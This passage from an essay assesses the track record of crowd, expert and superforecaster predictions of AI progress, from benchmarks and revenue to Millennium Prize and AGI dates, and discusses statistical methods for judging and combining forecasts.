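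Metaculus did better the following year, with forecasts for June 2023 that were close on both MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt ranked its crowd equal to himself, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The ranking is a little circular because Steinhardt judged the tournament's forecasts partly by how plausible they looked given Metaculus's newer forecast. The tournament had asked about 2024, so the outcomes were not yet known.

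*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. Overall, the Metaculus forecasts showed no bias toward fast or slow progress, but they were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of research papers. Some of those measures may be weak indicators of AI progress (one tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations). Most of the questions resolved before or soon after GPT-4 came out.

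Prieto also found that questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and at that size extra people probably add little accuracy because forecasters share some of the same errors. The forecasts were only modestly better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. They scored 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for an even spread and 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site.

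### A year of forecasts by AI enthusiasts

The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it found through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI described them as junior AI professionals with short timelines, so one might expect them to have overestimated progress. The table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025. The starting values include the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open.

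| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
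| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right. That is a bit generous, because its article originally used an OSWorld result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. Of the five forecasts, two were almost exact, two were more than 12 points too low and one was 7 points too high. The RE-Bench match is also based on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Still, these forecasters came much closer than the tournament's participants had, though they were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three.

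The forecasters were not always careful. Some predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on its tasks. On Cybench, where the median forecast was furthest off, several respondents called the benchmark hard and didn't extrapolate from its earlier scores. Others expected companies not to publish high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The revenue forecast missed by more, and the causes are easier to separate. The companies earned 1.9 times the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is 1.2 times the median forecast. The outdated starting figure and some caution explain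 that gap. Actual revenue was 1.6 times the $19.2 billion because it grew faster than those respondents expected. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, this unexpected growth accounts for about 70% of the miss.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans most worried about technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a round number.

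The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical and biological risk would rise to "high", but it did. Many had thought it would be hard for a model to invent a new threat, and overlooked that a model could also qualify by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training.

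Forecasters in this group who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Three of the project's staff, who have some of the shortest timelines in the field, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their worst errors were overestimates of progress on RE-Bench and SWE-bench.

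### Expert forecasts that AI has already overtaken

LEAP began only in the summer of 2025, but AI has already passed several of its forecasts for the end of 2026 and later.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Public: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 2026 |
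| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026 |

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that the top score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists expected lower scores. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's volunteers had made a closer forecast around the start of 2025.

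The LiveCodeBench forecast of 33% for 2030 was almost certainly too low, since Todd reports a record of 53% by the end of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the forecast, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two. On a test that short, a model that can solve a third of such problems could easily score anywhere from 13% to 53% by luck.

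The forecasts of task length were more reasonable than they look. The experts' forecast for December implied a doubling about every seven months, but one model accounted for nearly all of that increase before the survey closed. Todd had predicted 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track.

Any list of overtaken forecasts is one-sided. A record can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too low at any time, but no one can know it was too high until 2030. The list is evidence that some forecasts were much too low, but it can't be used to work out how often the panel's forecasts were too low.

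LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected its Millennium Prize forecast between August 18 and September 15, 2025, and experts, superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers. A single occurrence of the event doesn't refute a 10% forecast. Some panelists also gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, so they considered a resolution by 2027 nearly impossible however good AI became. Others wrongly thought that current AI methods could apply known techniques but could not produce the new concepts that such a problem needs.

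AI researchers had expected a much longer wait. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one 21 months after the survey. If the chance had been the same every year, a median of thirty years would imply only about a 4% chance of success that soon. LEAP's expert forecasts from summer 2025 reach 50% around 2037, assuming a straight line between 2030 and 2040, though that question only required AI to help solve the problem. The LEAP panel therefore expected a shorter wait than the researchers did, but it had also seen AI win gold at the Olympiad that July.

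Todd gave the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He says Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### The researchers' older milestones

AI Impacts has asked researchers about narrower milestones since 2016, so their forecasts have had the longest time to be tested. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 of them in 2023. The forecasts from the 2016 survey looked very accurate. About as many milestones had arrived early as late, and only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range (AI still could not beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds). The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would be able to write high school history essays in 2023.

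The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. In 2023, Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none on time or late. This count is limited evidence, because the earliest date they had given for any milestone was 2024, so none could be late yet. The stronger evidence is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If the forecasts were well calibrated, one would expect at most about three such surprises among the 32 milestones.

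Some of the milestones that AI researchers were asked to forecast in a 2022 survey had already been reached. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027. Such questions may have confused respondents, who could reasonably assume that nobody would ask about something already done. That confusion doesn't explain the forecasts for five other milestones, which ChatGPT reached three months after the survey and which the median researcher had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

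Alexander suspects that respondents choose a delay that sounds about right for a hard problem, whatever the year. The answers give this some support. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's date moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 researchers may have been lucky that ten years was roughly correct for many tasks. Alexander also recalls an old joke, Platt's law, that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away, and the 2054 median was also thirty years away.

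The worst forecasts on the list were again in mathematics. For proving new theorems worthy of a top journal, the median was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides the Millennium problem, so even the second forecast was more than a decade too late. The dates forecast in 2016 for 28 of the 32 milestones have passed or fall this year, so grading the whole list again would give a much fairer test than was possible in 2023. That test would include physical tasks such as folding laundry, on which researchers had been too optimistic.

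### Which groups were least slow

Todd compared the main groups' forecasts with outcomes over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that developments these leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

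This is one participant's informal assessment. Todd was a LEAP panelist who had argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports his earlier view. But he does grade five forecasts he made on the panel. The outcome fell within his stated range for three, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He also says most forecasters, himself included, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

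His verdict on company leaders is lenient, because a prediction that takes three times as long as promised is far off proportionally, even if the delay is only a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions strictly by their deadlines, had resolved five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman on agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. However, the site collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

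The *AI 2027* scenario is a more measurable case of forecasts that were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% when data from the first half of 2026 came in. The scenario was therefore a third to a half too fast, which is much closer than the researchers' median forecast for the Millennium Prize, which was 28 years too late. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

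All of these rankings come from a period of fast AI progress. A group that always predicts rapid progress will look accurate in such a period whether or not it has any skill, just as the tournament's experts would have looked accurate if green hydrogen had become cheap. Separating skill from optimism requires cases where progress was slow, and the AI record has few. One small case comes from AI Digest's survey, where the respondents who expected the fastest progress overestimated it on software engineering and did no better than others overall.

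There are also fewer independent tests than there seem to be. The tournament, Steinhardt's contest and Metaculus's 2023 forecasts all used MATH and MMLU, and AI Digest and LEAP both used FrontierMath. Scores on different benchmarks also rise together, since a better model usually does better on all of them, and many of the same people forecast in several of these exercises. The evidence that crowds underestimate benchmark progress therefore comes from about three or four surprises: the arrival of models that could do school and contest mathematics in 2022, the later jump to Olympiad gold, and the faster progress of 2025 and 2026. There is even less evidence on which crowd forecasts best, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions only in the tournament and LEAP.

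### Ignored trends and faster trends

Crowd forecasts of AI progress have erred in three ways. Some underestimated progress because forecasters ignored existing trends, which better habits would fix. Others underestimated it because the trends themselves sped up, so even a forecaster with good habits would have been too slow. In other cases, there was no trend worth extending.

Hypermind's forecasters clearly neglected existing methods when they predicted MMLU scores for June 2023. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two of those methods would give 74.2%. People who called Cybench hard without analyzing it further made a similar mistake.

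For MATH in 2021, however, forecasters had no trend to extrapolate, because researchers had tried only a few models on it and all had done badly. The forecasters' mistake was being too confident. A commenter on Steinhardt's first article noted that scores on another language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters who had considered such cases would still have guessed too low, but they would have given a large jump a higher probability.

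Todd attributes his misses mostly to progress being faster than he expected. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible, but the faster trend continued. The same explanation fits the revenue forecasts, since revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year when people had expected it to double or triple.

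He also admits that he misread the trend. Benchmark scores tend to multiply while they are low. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in its first year. Adding two points a year gives 10% after four years, but doubling every year gives 32%. A forecaster who adds points will therefore guess far too low, even if the growth rate stays the same. Doubling has to stop before 100%, and on SWE-bench, where scores were already above 70%, the forecasters who expected steep gains guessed too high.

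Acceleration may now matter more to forecasts than it did. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which prompted the revised timelines of November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part of this acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario had been too fast on most measures until then. If they are right, forecasts that extend the trend of the past few years will again underestimate the pace of progress.

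Crowds mostly underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores would rise, but forecasters who now steepen every forecast to compensate could overestimate what AI can do in office work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff give to AI. Real work is messier than tests that a computer can grade, and the tasks AI can complete in it are much shorter. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied.

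## Whether short-range accuracy supports long-range dates

People who trust an AGI date because of a crowd's record assume that forecasters who predicted the last year or two of AI well are more likely to be right about the next few decades. This is plausible, since knowledge of AI and honesty about uncertainty help with both. But it holds only if good scores come mostly from skill rather than luck and that skill still helps over decades.

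Forecasts tend to be less accurate the further ahead they look. In the economic forecasts that Reia and Fontanari studied, short-range forecasts were on average about three times as accurate as long-range ones. The blogger niplav found that on the prediction sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, early forecasts on a question were generally less accurate than late ones. But questions with a longer range drew slightly more accurate forecasts, presumably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. Both effects were tiny, and the date of AGI is not an easy question.

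### What 38 questions could detect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament partly to learn whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views about the long run. Once 38 questions had resolved, it compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

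Risk is not the same as timing, but the tournament's AGI dates show a similar pattern. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Yet in a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. (The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests.)

Even forecasters with excellent short-range records disagree about AGI. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while Samotsvety, using a different definition, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by that year.

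The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests of 100 yes-or-no questions. When one forecaster's probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points and another's by 15, the better forecaster won only 78% of the time. In one simulated contest with 300 entrants, some of them almost perfect, the winner was most often around 100th in true accuracy. The best entrants gave nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores, and a few of the many weaker entrants beat them by luck.

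With fewer questions, luck matters more. Suppose every event really has a 50% chance. One forecaster always says 50%, and another says 40% or 60% at random. The second forecaster has about a 15% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and about a 31% chance over 38.

Luck also hides any link between skill and beliefs. If a share $R$ of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting skill and the rest from luck, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

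$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R} .$$

With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If $R$ were one fifth, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-range views would appear as about 0.13 and probably fall short of significance. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.27, which the institute would very likely have detected. One fifth is only an illustrative value, but it suggests that the result counts against a strong link and does little to rule out a modest one.

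The long-range answers were unstable too. During the tournament, superforecasters who answered the Bostrom question put the chance of an affirmation by 2050 at about 21%. Just after the tournament, its superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The later survey set a higher bar (AI that can cheaply replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation) and had more respondents, so the answers don't contradict each other. But if changing the wording and respondents can move the forecast this much, no measure of short-range skill will correlate with it very well.

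The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on AI alone might be a better guide to AGI dates, but it would be based on even fewer questions.

### Agreeing on benchmarks, disagreeing on AGI

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a more direct comparison, because its participants also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Epoch AI split them into those who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the survey's five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Higher scores were better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

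A year of benchmark results gave no reason to prefer the earlier or the later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The group expecting HLMI earlier forecast higher benchmark scores on average, but its forecasts were not clearly more or less accurate. The test covered only five benchmarks in one year, and a longer one might show a difference in accuracy between the groups.

Accuracy on short-range forecasts might not support long-range dates, because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they show. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark progress tracks progress toward AGI.

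Suppose Dora and Emil agree that the length of software task AI can complete in tests will double every six months. They also agree that AI can now handle tasks of about an hour in real jobs, and that AGI will need to handle tasks of 160 hours, or about a month's work, which is a little over seven doublings away. Dora thinks real work will keep pace with the tests, so she expects AGI in under four years. Emil thinks real work is messier and that AI's ability there will double only every two years, so he expects to wait almost fifteen. Because they make the same forecast for next year's test results, they will be scored as equally accurate, and only a measure of real work can show which of them is closer.

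Specialists have the same disagreement. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI. METR did so because people still disagreed significantly about what measurements of AI's research ability imply for the real world.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the tournament's organizers, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. It offers a less flattering explanation for why long-range views diverge, suggesting that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear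 if worried participants sincerely expected slow change followed by fast change. Dora's forecasts are also ordinary for next year and extreme for ten years from now.

Skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to real-world effects, even within a single year. AI Digest's participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, an average of about 81% of these ranges contained it, but for AI companies' revenue only 58% did. One surprising year for revenue could by itself produce this gap, since everyone was forecasting the same number. Still, forecasting AGI dates requires much harder judgments about real-world ability than forecasting revenue does.

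### The revision test

There is a way to look for mistakes in a long-range forecast without waiting for the outcome. A coherent forecaster's probability for a fixed event should not drift in a direction that the forecaster could have predicted. If $p_t$ is the probability today and $p_{t+1}$ the probability next year, then

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything the forecaster knows today}\,\right].$$

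A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect they might give later. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 can consistently think they are equally likely to say 40% or 20% a year from now. But if they expect to say 40%, they already believe the evidence points that way and should say 40% today. Zvi Mowshowitz informally applies this test when he complains that forecasters should have shortened their timelines months before November 2026.

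The test does not require rises and falls to be equally common. A forecaster at 30% might see an 80% chance of moving up to 35% and a 20% chance of dropping to 10%, which also averages 30%. This forecaster could revise upward several years in a row without making a mistake. A drift counts against a crowd only if it continues for longer, or goes further, than the crowd should have thought likely.

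The test only works for the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, though people often apply it to median dates. The published curves allow a rough conversion from median dates to such probabilities. For years without a published figure, the table gives a linear interpolation between the two nearest published figures.

| Fixed event | Successive probabilities |
|---|---|
| HLMI by 2029, AI Impacts surveys | Above 10% (2016), 10% (2022), above 10% (2023) |
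| HLMI by 2061, AI Impacts surveys | 50% (2016), just over 50% (2022), about 57% (2023) |
| General AI by April 2030, Metaculus | 50% (February 2025), about 38% (August 2025), about 33% (October 2025) |

Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' median date moved 14 years earlier, but the chance they gave HLMI by 2061 rose by only about seven percentage points. The combined curve is nearly flat in those decades, so a small change in probability moves the median a long way. The chance they gave HLMI by 2029 fell and then rose, rather than moving steadily in one direction.

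The median date moved earlier from each survey to the next across all four. But if each of the three changes were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. AI Impacts also surveyed different people each time, so part of any change may come from who replied.

Metaculus forecasts moved in one direction for longer before reversing. The median date for general AI went from around 2070 in 2020 to 2040 in October 2022 and 2030 in February 2025. Such a long run suggests the crowd was too slow to learn from the news. But anyone who bet in February 2025 that it would continue would have lost money over the rest of the year, as the estimated chance of general AI by April 2030 fell by about a third. Metaculus's changing membership also makes it hard to say whether any one person's forecasts were incoherent.

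LEAP avoids this problem by asking the same people about the same year. Their average estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose, and the Forecasting Research Institute also reports which level of impact each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and that answer replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice among superforecasters.

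However, one revision can't show a predictable drift, and some panelists moved the other way. The 264 people who answered twice also aren't 264 separate pieces of evidence, since they had all seen the same nine months of AI news. The same goes for the groups that shortened their timelines in November 2026. A second and third rise in LEAP would be better evidence that the panel adjusts too slowly.

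Forecasters can also adjust too much. While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the news and about 10% too high after it. One case doesn't show that crowds regularly overreact, but if they did, part of each jump toward earlier dates would later reverse, and readers could allow for that in advance.

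### A horizon that keeps moving

If forecasters always place AGI about the same number of years away, their predicted dates must keep moving later. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, the study found that forecasters tend to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the forecast. It also found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset was limited and that most historical predictions were informal, with vague targets.

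In 2016, Katja Grace pointed out that the published data behind the comparison of experts with non-experts did not divide people into those groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each prediction was reached, and they agreed that this was an error. The comparison can't support the conclusion that expertise doesn't help, though people still cite it as evidence for that.

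The finding about the moving horizon doesn't depend on that column. But a horizon that recedes is not always a sign of bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't yet arrived. The median is then always about 20 years away. In 2030, this person would give a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. If nothing happened by 2031, the chance by 2050 would fall to 48.2%. This passes the revision test, because there was also a 3.4% chance that AGI would arrive during the year and the probability would jump to 100%:

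$$0.034 \times 100\% + 0.966 \times 48.2\% \approx 50\% .$$

On this view, any 20-year period had a 50% chance of passing without AGI, so 60 years had a one-in-eight chance. A long series of missed dates is therefore some, but not overwhelming, evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic.

If nothing else changes, a coherent forecaster's median date should also move later as time passes, but the researchers' dates have moved earlier. Either they learned something that made AGI look nearer, or their earlier forecasts were too cautious.

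### How independent the methods are

Sarma and colleagues argue that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier AGI dates, and that this agreement across independent methods is stronger evidence than any one group's forecasts. They rate the robustness of the shift as high and that of any specific date as low.

The value of this agreement depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each of the three methods is twice as likely to produce an earlier forecast than before if AGI is near as it is otherwise. Three such shifts would multiply the odds of AGI being near by eight if the methods are fully independent, but only by two if all three just reflect the same news.

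The tournament's written explanations show how much forecasters using one method can borrow from others. Hadshar quotes a team that supported shorter timelines by citing Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when enough computing power for transformative AI will be available. The team also wrote that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question closely. Its discussion drew on all three of the methods that Sarma and colleagues count as independent. The tournament's superforecasters still gave much later dates than those on Metaculus, so the borrowing had limits.

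The forecasters overlap as well. Cotra, who works at METR, came third in AI Digest's survey. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

Models based on computing power have the best claim to independence, because they start from data on chips and spending. But the people who build them must also assume how computing power translates into AGI, and they read the same news as everyone else. Modest changes in that assumption can move the date by decades.

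The agreement makes it unlikely that one badly worded survey or a change in Metaculus's membership caused the whole shift. It is also good evidence, as are the scored forecasts, that AI improved faster than many kinds of forecaster had expected. But that is evidence about recent progress, and people like Dora and Emil will disagree about how relevant it is to AGI.

### Guesses that policy cannot avoid

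No crowd has yet shown skill at forecasting something like AGI decades ahead, so it is fair to ask why anyone should use these dates. 80,000 Hours reviewed five kinds of expert forecast, found none especially reliable, and concluded that they neither confirm nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, is already acting on a guess about its benefits and harms. Grace argues that when there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for urgent further analysis, and doesn't claim that they are highly reliable.

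This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore AGI until forecasting improves, because planning as if AGI were fifty years away also relies on a forecast. But it doesn't show that a crowd's median is the best available guess. The tournament's median forecast did no better than extending existing trends, and a planner could prepare for a range of dates instead of choosing one. Grace's other argument is that a survey can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, which is true even if every forecast in the survey turns out to be wrong.

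Longer-range questions are starting to resolve, but the scores can be misleading. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The solution of September 2026 settles all three forecasts, with Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, where lower is better. The 2040 forecast scores best only because an event that arrives early makes every later deadline come true as well, and the experts gave later deadlines higher probabilities. The scores therefore don't show that the experts were better at forecasting fifteen years ahead than two.

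More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. The economic questions may be the most useful, because they measure AI's effects outside benchmarks.

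The AGI question is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. The median across all 12 to 15 experts who answered was 3%. If Bostrom affirms AGI, a reader who now considers the 1% and 9% forecasts equally credible would put about 90% on the AI experts' forecast having been the better one. If he does not, the same reader would favor the superforecasters' forecast by only 52% to 48%, because both groups thought an affirmation unlikely.

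## Tests of weighting, discussion and AI forecasters

A plain median counts a careless guess as much as a careful forecast. Researchers have tried to improve on it by giving more weight to people with good track records, using people's guesses about one another's answers, having forecasters debate, and adding AI systems to the crowd. Each method has had some success, mostly on questions with known answers or on events less than a year away.

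### Weighting by track record

A weighted average multiplies each person's probability $p_i$ by a weight $w_i$:

$$P=\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One simple weight is 1 divided by a person's average Brier score, so that people with smaller past errors count for more. Suppose Finn, Greta and Hugo have scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, which give them weights of 10, 5 and 4. If they give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 60%, the plain mean is 43% and the weighted mean is 36%.

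In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported on two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament with more than 2,400 participants. A prediction market was more accurate than the plain average of people's stated probabilities. But teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and corrected the combined forecast for over- or underconfidence. That comparison doesn't show how much weighting by track record alone contributed.

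A cruder method is to quiz people and keep only the top scorers. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried this with students who predicted American football games. The majority view of all the students was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 59% for the top fifth on a football quiz. For the 2018 American elections, selecting people by a politics quiz hardly helped, with 79.6% accuracy for the top scorers and 79.1% for everyone. People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics did slightly worse than the full group, at 77.3%.

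Weighting forecasters by their geopolitical record would have made the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI benchmarks worse, because experts predicted the benchmarks better than superforecasters did. Weighting the two groups equally would have given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 17%. Giving superforecasters three times the experts' weight would have lowered that to about 13%.

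Forecasters' records on AI questions can't yet separate skill from optimism, which makes it hard to weight forecasters by those records alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a disagreement about how to interpret forecasters' misses on AI. Good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly. Some people think this habit fails in AI, where reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws works better. Others think the usual methods had one large miss, between 2022 and 2026, and should work again afterward. If they are right, shifting weight to the optimists now would be a mistake.

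### Answers more popular than people predicted

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule for choosing a crowd's answer without using its members' track records. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more support than people predicted.

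Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and on average predict 90% yes votes, while the other 35 say no and predict 70%. The average prediction is then

$$0.65 \times 90\% + 0.35 \times 70\% = 83\% .$$

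Only 65% voted yes, so "yes" did worse than predicted. "No" got 35% when people had predicted 17%, so the rule correctly picks "no".

The rule assumes that an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and that people have a rough idea of how the vote would split in each case. Someone in the crowd must also have the relevant evidence. Prelec and colleagues proved that, under idealized versions of these assumptions, the rule finds the answer best supported by the crowd's evidence. That answer can still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

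Across 490 questions with known answers, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Its results on art prices may be the most relevant to AGI. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. A typical professional put a $100,000 work in the right price range about 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel put it above $30,000 only 10% of the time. Voting counted the same general knowledge once for each person. A survey about AGI could have the same problem if every respondent starts from the belief that major technologies take decades.

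The rule has done less well on future events. Rutchick and colleagues compared it with a majority vote and with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

| Correct predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football games, top quiz scorers | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
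| Elections, top quiz scorers | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule helped slightly when people knew the subject, but it never beat the statistical forecasts. Nobody knows next week's score the way some people know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital. An AGI survey might include a few people with such private knowledge, such as employees who have used unreleased systems. But if 40% of researchers said AGI would exist by 2035, after predicting that only 25% would say so, the rule would select "yes" even if nobody had special knowledge and the researchers had just misjudged their colleagues.

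### How well people know their peers' views

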